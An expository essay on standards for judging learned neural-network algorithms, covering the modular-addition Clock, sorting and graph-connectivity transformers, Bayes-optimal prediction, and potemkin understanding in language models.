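# What standard should judge whether a learned algorithm is interpretable or optimal?

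## What a learned algorithm is, and the two things that can be judged

A learned algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that a trained neural network carries out to turn an input into an output. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication and addition, whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights automatically, changing them a little at a time until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The final weights determine the procedure, but an engineer can look up every weight and still not know what the procedure is. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its members disagree, with each other and with their critics, about what makes a learned procedure good and what makes a description of it good.

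Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of training. The architecture is the fixed layout of operations. The data are the examples. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The last ingredient is the learning rule. In its basic form the training program works out, for every weight, which way a tiny change would raise the loss, and then moves the weight a short distance the other way:

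new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the list of those slopes, one per weight, and the learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. The rule has no term for the procedure the weights carry out, so two sets of weights with the same loss count as equally good even if they reach their answers in very different ways. Training starts from random weights, so which set it produces is partly a matter of chance.

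A programmer who writes a sorting routine specifies the steps that produce its behaviour. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the developers of a neural network design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some architectures mirror the steps of a known signal-processing method, which explains the role of the layers but not what the learned weights encode. Researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value, and Simon and colleagues see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity.

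### Function, algorithm and implementation

Two machines can do the same job by different procedures, so it helps to have separate words for the job and the procedure. The standard vocabulary dates from 1982 and comes from David Marr, a vision scientist who distinguished three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information. The level of computational theory states the goal, meaning which output should go with which input. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs, and what steps lead from one to the other. The level of implementation covers the physical or software medium in which those steps happen. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) applies these levels to neural networks.

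Selection sort and merge sort can both put the list 7, 2, 9, 4 in ascending order. Selection sort finds the smallest number, moves it to the front, and repeats with the remaining numbers. It needs three comparisons to find the 2, two to find the 4, and one to order 7 and 9, for a total of six. Merge sort splits the list into 7, 2 and 9, 4 and orders each pair with one comparison. It then combines 2, 7 with 4, 9 by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. This takes three more comparisons, for a total of five.

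Selection sort and merge sort are identical at Marr's top level because they sort every list into the same order. At the middle level they are different algorithms, and the difference in the number of comparisons they make grows with the length of the list. For a thousand items, selection sort needs 499,500 comparisons and merge sort needs fewer than 10,000. Running either method with numbered cards instead of on a laptop changes only the bottom level.

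A trained network fits this scheme. Its function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, and its implementation is the weights and the chip that multiplies them. The algorithm is harder to specify. Davies and Khakzar call it a trivial application of the scheme to say that the algorithm is the full sequence of multiplications and additions. That description is true but useless, as a log of every transistor switch would be for explaining merge sort. A more useful description takes interpretation, and behaviour alone will not settle which description is right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that two networks with identical behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways. Behaviour is still evidence, however. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends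 studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which can be characteristic of a particular algorithm, much as the time taken to sort a long list would indicate which sorting method was running.

### Modular addition and the Clock

Modular addition is among the best-known tasks for which researchers have recovered a learned algorithm from the weights. The sum of a and b modulo P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P. For example, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 is 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

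Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to do this with P = 113. Its single layer had an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the input, followed by 512 simple units called neurons. The training data contained 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830. The network received the numbers as bare labels, so nothing in the input showed that 5 is next to 6.

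Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 percent while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low, as it would if the model had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and called them "grokking". Memorisation could not explain the correct answers on unseen pairs, and Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the model was producing them.

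The method places the numbers from 0 to P − 1 evenly around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is a frequency that sets how many times the numbers go around the circle, so they go around twice when k = 2. If the circle has radius 1, the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network's first table of weights, the embedding, turns each number into coordinates of this kind.

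Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The network does not hold the angles themselves, only their coordinates, but school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the combined angle from the four that are available:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention part and the neurons approximately compute these products. The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because adding P to a number changes its angle by a whole number of turns, which leaves the sine and cosine unchanged.

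What remains is to turn a position on the circle into an answer. For every candidate c the network computes a score, and the highest score wins. A third identity supplies it:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, the values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so this step is only a weighted sum. The result equals 1 when c is the right answer and is less than 1 for every other candidate. The network does this at several frequencies at once, and the score for c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over those frequencies.

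With P = 7, the whole computation is small enough to follow by hand. One step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Together they make nine steps, or about 462.9 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9 degrees, which is two steps, the position of 2. The scores for the seven candidates at the three possible frequencies, weighted equally, are as follows.

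| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

In the first column of scores, 2 scores highest, but 1 and 3 are close. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a cosine is nearly flat around its peak, so the right answer's neighbours score almost as well. With 113 numbers on the circle and k = 1, the gap between first and second place would be about 0.0015. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score about −2.

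Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of splitting signals into waves. Its more common name, the Clock, comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), in which Zhong, Liu and colleagues also found similar networks that use a different procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), though, treats both as versions of one procedure. Nobody designed the networks to use trigonometry, and a person would do the task by adding and subtracting. Sharkey and colleagues cite the case as a warning that a network can match human answers on a simple task using a method that researchers recognise only afterwards.

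### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers use a small set of concepts and operations to test claims about a network's internals, such as the claim that it runs the Clock. A network's activations are the values that pass through it on a particular input. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the space of activations that correlates with a concept and causally affects how the network handles it. Often the structure is a direction, a particular weighted mix of many neurons, since single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

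Williams and colleagues complain that "feature" sometimes means the thing inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world that it stands for. They borrow the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the first and "content" for the second. In the modular addition network, one vehicle is a direction across the 512 neurons, and its content is the value of cos(w(a + b)) at some frequency. Nanda and colleagues located ten such directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. In every case, the predicted wave explained more than 90 percent of the variance in the activations along the direction.

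A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Here it runs from the embedding, through the attention part and the neurons that multiply the coordinates, to the output weights that score the candidates. The evidence so far is only a resemblance, and a wave could be present in the activations without affecting the answer. To rule that out, researchers intervene in the network's computation.

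Ablation means removing a part, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measuring how the output changes. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's final scores, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except those frequencies, the loss fell by 70 percent, which suggests that the rest was noise for this task. They also erased only the ten directions from the neurons' activations. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal odds (about 4.73).

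By running ablations on snapshots from throughout training, Nanda and colleagues found that the network developed the Clock before the sudden jump in accuracy that makes grokking look like a moment of discovery. The network memorised for about 1,400 passes through the data, then built up the Clock gradually over the next 8,000, with almost no visible change in test accuracy. Accuracy jumped later, while a penalty on large weights was removing the memorised answers. For thousands of passes, one set of weights therefore held two procedures for the same task. Without that penalty or some similar pressure, the networks never generalised.

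Patching, the other main intervention, replaces an activation with the one from a different run. Suppose we think a network uses the Clock to add modulo 7. We run it on 5 + 1, whose answer is 6, and store the activations that encode the combined angle. Then we run it on 5 + 4 and overwrite the same activations with the stored ones. If the account is right, the network should now answer 6. If it still answers 2, the sum must reach the output by some other route. Researchers usually report the effect as the network's score on some measure in the normal run minus its score in the patched run.

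Barez and colleagues use such interventions to define two properties of a circuit. It is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it carries activations from an unrelated or corrupted input. Modular addition is an unusually tidy case, since few circuits in larger networks are small, necessary and sufficient. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 percent of a behaviour, partly because networks often have redundant pathways, so a second component compensates when a researcher removes the first.

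Much of the interest in learned algorithms concerns how they handle unfamiliar inputs. The 70 percent of pairs that Nanda and colleagues held back were new to the network but of the same kind as the training pairs. Generalising outside the training distribution is harder, as when a network trained on lists of up to ten numbers gets a list of fifty. A clean algorithm, meaning a short general procedure that is correct on every valid input, would still work. A heuristic, meaning a simple rule that helps on some inputs and fails on others, may not. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. This rule works well on holiday photographs but fails on a fish in the sea, and testing it on more holiday photographs would not reveal the problem.

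### Judging the algorithm and judging the explanation

Two questions about the Clock are easy to confuse. One is whether adding angles is a good way to do modular addition, which is a question about the network. The other is whether "it adds angles" is a good account of these particular weights, which is a question about the researchers' explanation. Networks had grokked modular addition before anyone could say how they did it, and explaining the algorithm did not change how good it was.

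The answers can come apart in either direction. Consider a lookup table, which stores the sum of every pair and reads off the right entry on request. That sentence is a complete explanation of it, and anyone who has the table can predict its output on every input. As an algorithm it is poor, though one has to say by what measure. A full table for P = 113 has 12,769 entries and never makes a mistake, so on error alone it is at least the equal of the Clock. On memory it does badly, because the number of entries grows with the square of P, and for P near a million it would need a trillion of them. A table of only the training pairs is worse again, with nothing to say about the other 70 percent. The philosopher Ned Block took the idea to its limit in 1981 with an imaginary machine that mimics intelligence by means of an enormous table of inputs and outputs, and Beckmann and Queloz place this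 "Blockhead" at the bottom of their scale of mechanisms. (A network that has memorised its data is a messier case than a table. Its weights contain no neat rows, and a full account of how they store 3,830 answers could be very long.)

Conversely, an excellent algorithm may have no good explanation. Networks predict the structure of proteins from their sequence, which people cannot do unaided, and their accuracy did not depend on anyone explaining it. Some algorithms may never be explainable. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may compute with concepts for which people have no words, and that some of their internal computations may have no faithful description in natural language.

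A good algorithm can also be given a bad explanation. One explanation of the modular addition network is that it adds its two numbers and subtracts 113 whenever the total is 113 or more. This is short and clear, and it predicts the right answer for every pair, but it is false as a description of the weights and does not explain why removing the frequency k = 14 does any damage. Whether that makes it a bad explanation or only an incomplete one depends on what explanations are for. Barez and colleagues propose scoring interpretability work on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. All five assess the account that researchers give, so an account of a terrible algorithm could score well on every one.

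Calling a network "not interpretable" is ambiguous, since it may mean that the network's procedure is tangled or that the available descriptions of it are poor. An algorithm is "optimal" only if it is best by a stated measure, such as error, steps or memory, for a stated distribution of inputs.

A learned algorithm can be judged by several standards. The most demanding is the best possible solution to the task, regardless of what it would take to find or run. Another is human thinking, by which the network does better the more closely its way of solving a problem resembles a person's. A third compares the algorithm only with others that a network with the same limits, including size and training, could learn and run.

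There are three standards for judging explanations. The first requires a readable algorithm whose steps correspond to causes inside the network, and the theory of causal abstraction defines this correspondence exactly. By the second, the better explanation is the one that predicts the network's behaviour more accurately, whether or not it is pleasant to read. The third rates an explanation by what people can do with it, such as repairing a fault or controlling the network's behaviour.

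## Judging the algorithm against the best possible solution

The most demanding way to judge a learned algorithm is to compare it with the best possible solution to its task. The result doesn't depend on who does the judging. Two researchers may disagree about whether the Clock is easy to understand, but they can settle by counting how many of the 12,769 sums it gets right and how many multiplications it uses. The comparison also extends to inputs that nobody has tried, because the definition of addition modulo 113 determines the right answer for every pair of numbers, including those the network never saw in training. A record of past accuracy covers only the inputs that were tested.

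The best argument for the standard is that researchers can use an algorithm's departures from the ideal procedure to predict its errors. For example, a researcher who knows that an image classifier recognises fish by the fingers of the angler holding them can predict its mistakes before seeing any.

### Lowest error and fewest steps

An algorithm can be statistically or computationally optimal. It is statistically optimal if it has the lowest possible expected error for a stated distribution of inputs. It is computationally optimal if it takes the fewest possible steps under a stated cost model, which defines how steps are counted. Proving computational optimality requires an upper bound, which shows that a particular algorithm does the job in a certain number of steps, and a lower bound, which shows that no algorithm can do it in fewer.

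Sorting four numbers is a small case where the two bounds match. Four numbers can arrive in 24 different orders, and a comparison has only two possible results, so four comparisons can distinguish at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 orders. Any method that compares pairs therefore needs at least five comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort never needs more than five, so no such method has a better worst case. For a thousand numbers, the same argument gives a lower bound of 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort needs at most 8,977, so a better method could reduce the worst case by no more than 5 percent.

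The lower bound applies only to algorithms that sort by comparing numbers. If the inputs are all whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can instead count how often each number occurs and produce the sorted list from those counts. The bound doesn't cover this method because it makes no comparisons between the inputs.

A network's error depends on which function it computes. Marr's levels separate that function from the algorithm, which is the series of steps used to compute it. We can therefore find that a network is statistically optimal without knowing what procedure it uses.

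### The Bayes-optimal predictor

Modular addition has one right answer per question, but in most prediction tasks the data are consistent with several answers, so even the best predictor will sometimes be wrong. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest expected error, given the data seen so far and the true prior distribution over tasks, which is how probable each possible task was before any data arrived. It averages the predictions of all the possible tasks, weighting each task by its prior probability and by how well it accounts for the data.

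The average is the best guess when the penalty is the squared error. For any guess g, the expected penalty is the variance of the true answer plus the squared distance between g and the answer's average. The guess doesn't affect the variance, so the expected penalty is smallest when g equals the average. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) derives the optimum in essentially this way for transformers that receive a few examples in their input and predict the next one.

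Suppose that y = wx + noise, where the slope w is unknown and the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The task is to estimate w from one observation, x = 1 and y = 2.

Least squares gives the slope that best fits the data. A slope of 2 fits the single point exactly, so w = 2.

A predictor that assumes a standard normal prior (mean 0, variance 1) treats large slopes as improbable and discounts the observation accordingly. The formula, a one-example case of the ridge estimator in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), is

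w = xy / (x² + noise variance) = 2 / 1.25 = 1.6

The third predictor assumes that w is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. A slope of 1 misses the observation by 1, and a slope of −1 misses it by 3. Under normal noise, the probability of a miss of size m is proportional to exp(−m² / 0.5), which gives exp(−2) for the first slope and exp(−18) for the second. The first slope is therefore about 8.9 million times as likely, and the average of the two slopes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9999998.

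The answers 2, 1.6 and 1 come from the same data, and each is optimal under its own assumptions. The table gives the expected squared error in w after one observation at x = 1, for three sources of true slopes.

| Source of the true slopes | Least squares | Standard normal prior | Prior of 1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
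| Normal, variance 100 | 0.25 | 4.16 | 85 |

Least squares uses no prior and has the same error in every case. The Bayes-optimal answer approaches it as the prior spreads out, and in the last row least squares is already within 0.001 of the optimum. The predictor whose prior allows only 1 or −1 has by far the lowest error when that prior is correct and by far the highest when it is wrong. We therefore can't judge a network that answers 1.6 without knowing the distribution its tasks are drawn from.

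Researchers avoid this problem by generating the tasks themselves, so that they know the prior. Even then, there are two candidates for the optimum. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) compares them. If the training data use a fixed list of slopes, the predictor with the lowest error on those data uses that list, just as the third predictor above uses the fact that w is 1 or −1. If every training example has a fresh slope from a normal distribution, the optimum is ridge regression. A network that perfectly matches the list-based predictor is optimal for its training data but may do badly on a new slope. If the list is long enough, ridge regression is close to optimal for both the training data and new slopes.

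Once the prior is fixed, the comparison can separate error caused by a poor algorithm from error caused by a hard problem. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a network's squared error into a Bayes gap, which measures the network's distance from the optimal predictor, and a posterior variance, which no predictor can avoid. In the middle row of the table, 0.20 of the 0.25 error for least squares is posterior variance, and only the remaining 0.05, the Bayes gap, counts against the algorithm.

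A gap of zero would still reveal little about how the network computes its predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that a trained transformer only approximates the input-output map that Bayes' rule would define, and doesn't apply the rule to an explicit prior. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses the Bayes predictor as a reference for numerical tests, without assuming that the network runs it. It also cites earlier evidence that transformers track the Bayes predictor on the families of functions they were trained on but depart from it on others.

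*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) reports the same limit in a task where the network also chooses its own evidence. The network has to guess a hidden answer, and can first request clues from several tools, each clue using up part of a budget. The task is small enough to compute the best policy exactly. However, which policy is best depends on the reward, and scoring individual steps can favour different actions from scoring the final answer. The researchers tested which policy a network had learned by comparing it with several candidates on sequences of events where the candidates disagree. This shows which candidate is closest, but they note that it doesn't identify a unique internal algorithm.

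### Two ways to sort a list

Very different algorithms can achieve an optimal score on the training distribution. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) reports on small transformers trained to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. Each network had two layers, although one is enough for the task, and each layer had a single attention head. Training used new random lists throughout, so memorising them was no help. The networks reached 100 percent accuracy early on, and training continued until the loss was close to zero.

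The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted perfectly, but in nearly all the others, the share of lists sorted correctly fell to about zero. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first group single-stage solutions and the second group two-stage solutions. All the networks saw the same training data in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed.

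On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the single-stage networks failed because the numbers were closer together. A network writes out the sorted list one number at a time, and at each step it has to find the next larger number. If the numbers come from 1 to 256, the average gap between neighbours in a sorted list of 16 is about 15. In a list of 64 it is about 4, and a list of 256 contains every number, so every gap is 1.

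A single-stage network spreads its attention over several nearby candidates, and its later parts seem to choose among them. This works when the candidates are well separated. In a two-stage network, the first attention layer mainly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. For gaps in between, the first layer appears to give the second an upper limit, which narrows its search. At eight times the training length, the first layer of a single-stage network gave noticeable attention to 8.7 candidates on average, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage network.

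The fault in single-stage networks also appears on short lists of consecutive numbers in scrambled order. When the researchers trained networks on lists of 32 numbers and tested them on 32 consecutive numbers, the two-stage networks got every prediction right and the single-stage networks got 89 percent right. Such a list would be expected in training with a frequency of about 10⁻³⁹, so these errors would have virtually no effect on the training loss.

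The standard is most useful in this case. On random lists of the training length, the two solutions are about equally close to optimal. But a sorting method should sort every list, and by that requirement one of them has a definite fault, which can be used to predict which inputs it will sort incorrectly. The ranking changes if the solutions are judged by how much computation they use, because the single-stage solution works just as well with half of its attention layers deleted.

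The more elaborate solution is not generally better. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, the two-stage solutions did worse on longer lists, apparently because they have trouble when many numbers are close to the minimum. The sorting result also depends on the network's design. In the networks they tested with two heads per layer, every solution was single-stage and handled longer lists.

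Researchers can partly control which solution emerges. With numbers from 1 to 128 and the same scale of starting weights (0.01) in both layers, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased that share to 100 percent, while raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 reduced it to zero. Neither of these small changes alters the task or its ideal solution.

### An algorithm and a shortcut for graphs

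In a second experiment, the outcome depended on the training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on graphs, which are sets of points (nodes), some of them joined by lines (edges). The transformers had to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path of edges connects them.

A simple algorithm determines whether two nodes are connected. It starts with a square table that has a row and a column for each node, with 1 where two nodes share an edge or are the same node, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by itself as a matrix gives the number of two-step routes between each pair of nodes, and the kth power gives the number of k-step routes, where a step may stay at the same node. In the chain A–B–C–D, the entry for A and D is 0 in the table, 0 in its square and 1 in its cube, because D is three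 steps from A. Two nodes are connected if their entry is above zero in a high enough power.

Ye and colleagues proved how long a path a transformer can handle, using a simplified architecture that is easier to analyse. Each layer can multiply together three copies of its input, so the maximum path length triples with each layer, from 3 steps with one layer to 9 with two and 3^L with L. They also proved that no choice of non-negative weights can handle longer paths on every graph. The networks they trained behaved as predicted even when weights could be negative. Two-layer networks were more than 99 percent accurate on pairs of nodes up to 9 steps apart and unreliable beyond that.

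One heuristic is to count the edges at each node and answer "connected" when both nodes have many. This is often right on typical random graphs.

The researchers trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge had an 8 percent chance of being present. On new graphs of this kind the networks were almost perfect, even though an answer counted as correct only if every pair in the graph was right. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero on two separate chains of ten nodes each, and also on two separate groups of ten in which every node had an edge to every other node in its group. Edge-counting would produce the second failure, since all the nodes have nine edges and the heuristic treats the two groups as connected. The first failure is more surprising, because the longest path in a chain of ten nodes is 9 steps, which a two-layer network is capable of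 handling.

According to Ye and colleagues, training strengthens the heuristic when a graph contains two connected nodes more than 9 steps apart, because the algorithm gives the wrong answer for them and the heuristic can give the right one. Graphs with unconnected parts have the opposite effect, because the heuristic reports connections in them that don't exist. The balance between the two kinds of graph determines which procedure dominates.

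To test this, the researchers removed every training graph with a path longer than the network could handle. The same two-layer transformer then succeeded on the two chains. In a simplified one-layer network, the algorithm's share of the weights (measured by their squared size) rose to nearly 100 percent. Leaving in a few graphs with longer paths did no harm. But the training data could also be too easy. A network that could handle 3-step paths failed on them when its training graphs had no paths longer than 2 steps.

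The heuristic reduced the error on the graphs that the network saw, so it was not a malfunction in training. A two-layer network may have had nothing much better available for the distant pairs, which would count in its favour under a standard that allows for the network's limits. Comparison with the ideal solution makes no such allowance. Every graph has a correct answer, and a procedure that connects two separate groups of nodes gets it wrong. Anyone who uses a program for connectivity will expect it to work on a chain, even if random graphs hardly ever look like chains or fully joined groups and the researchers chose both because they are awkward. One could object to 32 consecutive numbers as a test on the same grounds.

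### When the known optimum is wrong

All of this assumes that people know the best possible solution. For sorting and connectivity, the right answers are known, but the least computation needed to find them is much harder to establish. In the autumn of 2026, some long-accepted beliefs about that minimum turned out to be false.

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which does this for n samples in about n log n operations. (Here log n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1, about 20 for a million samples.) On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released several hundred AI-generated mathematical results. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that they included methods for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers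 that take fewer than n log n steps. The saving is minute, replacing log n with log n to a power of roughly 0.9999999999999, and Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for it.

Harvey (2026), who developed the previous record-holder with Joris van der Hoeven, assessed the second result in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. Experts had widely believed n log n to be optimal for multiplication, and Harvey remarked that this result, unlike most of the others in the release, was not supposed to be true. Harvey also considered the improvement enormous in theoretical terms, since the advances of the previous decades had all been far smaller.

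OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform on November 24, in the standard theoretical model. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains this model, called a linear circuit. Each step forms a weighted sum of two available values, with any weights, and an algorithm is judged by its number of steps. The minimum for n samples is about n times the square root of log n. The proven upper and lower bounds agree except for an arbitrarily small extra power of the logarithm, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified both. For a million samples, the square root reduces the FFT's log n factor from 20 to about 4.5. Scanners and phones will keep using the FFT because the model leaves out moving data and reading memory, which take up most of the running time of real programs.

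This is a problem for the standard, because a network that had learned the FFT could have passed as optimal in September and not in December, with no change to its weights. People can also make the opposite mistake and believe that a better solution exists than actually does. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as some power of n, and a long-standing conjecture held that the power is 2, which would make multiplying them almost as fast as writing them down. Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that the true value is 9/4. If that is right, anyone who believed the conjecture would have judged a method that achieved 9/4 to be suboptimal, although no method can do better.

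But the results of 2026 overturned only conjectures, not theorems. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern published a proof of an n log n lower bound for the Fourier transform, assuming that no constant in the circuit is larger than 1 in absolute value. His theorem still holds, because the new circuits can beat n log n only by using larger constants. A benchmark that rests on a proved lower bound will not change as long as the cost model stays the same. The same is true of the five comparisons for sorting four numbers and of the Bayes-optimal error of 0.20 in the regression example, which follows from a few lines of algebra once the prior and the noise are given.

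People who call a learned algorithm optimal or suboptimal should therefore say which measure they mean and whether anyone has proved the bound, since often nobody has. For example, no one knows the true prior for predicting the next word of ordinary text, or has a useful lower bound on the steps required. The standard works best where researchers generate the tasks themselves or where mathematics fixes the answer, as with the sums people give to language models.

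## Judging the algorithm against human thinking

Nobody can calculate the best way to summarise a letter or to decide whether a sentence sounds natural, but most adults do both well. Human thinking is an obvious standard for tasks like these.

People are the clearest example we have of general competence. The same person can follow a recipe, settle a quarrel and learn a card game. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so we should expect some resemblance to human thinking. Human-like mistakes are also easier to anticipate. An accountant knows roughly what a tired bookkeeper gets wrong and checks for it, but those checks may miss the errors of a system with different weaknesses.

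The most developed argument for the standard concerns exams. An exam contains only a few of the many possible questions about a subject, yet we trust it to show what a student understands. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand things in few and predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

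### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and H is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which the following is true:

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

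Suppose people only ever hold three views of the haiku: that it has 5-7-5 syllables, that it has 5-8-5, or that any three lines will do. One question, whether a certain 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, is then enough to test a person's understanding, because only people with the correct view will say no. Such a question is called a keystone. But a language model might pass this test and still wrongly reject 5-7-5 poems that don't mention nature. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

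To measure it, they used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, generate an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce a rhyme in it.

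The overall "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The classification figure is the error rate doubled, so that 1 means guessing, and the actual error rate was about 28 percent. In a separate test, models generated an example or a non-example of a concept and then classified it as one or the other. Their average inconsistency was 0.22 on a scale from 0 (always consistent) to 1 (no better than chance), ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

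*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap because the whole argument depends on a claim about people. The researchers did check whether definitions were too easy a test. When they also required several correct classifications, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

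Those models are now old, but Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, found a similar gap in newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They tested five models on 400 puzzles from ARC, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver applies it to a new grid. The models produced the right grid for 63 to 89 percent of the puzzles. The models then had to use each rule in five other ways: write it as a program, spot pairs of grids that break it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. They passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles.

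Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests gives only a 59 percent chance of passing them all. More tellingly, when a model's program was correct on the original examples but the model's own answer on another test was wrong, the program gave the same wrong answer only 21 percent of the time. Most of these errors therefore did not come from applying a slightly mistaken rule consistently. Beger and colleagues ran no formal study of people either, but people probably also give some answers that don't follow the rule they state, just as they sometimes break grammar rules they can state.

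### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what someone does with that knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, reformulate the distinction so that it doesn't presuppose a human mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material may fail from nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily question whether a language model's success shows competence but almost never question whether its failure shows a lack of it.

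They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the habit of reading every failure as incompetence. This habit overlooks auxiliary factors, which affect a test's result but aren't part of the ability being tested. For example, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. One was to ask it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, and the other was to check which sentence it gives the higher probability. Checking the probabilities often gave better results, because answering questions about grammar is an extra task.

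Too little computation can also hide an ability. For example, a model may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. Interference between mechanisms can hide an ability too, as when memorised answers hid the Clock during training.

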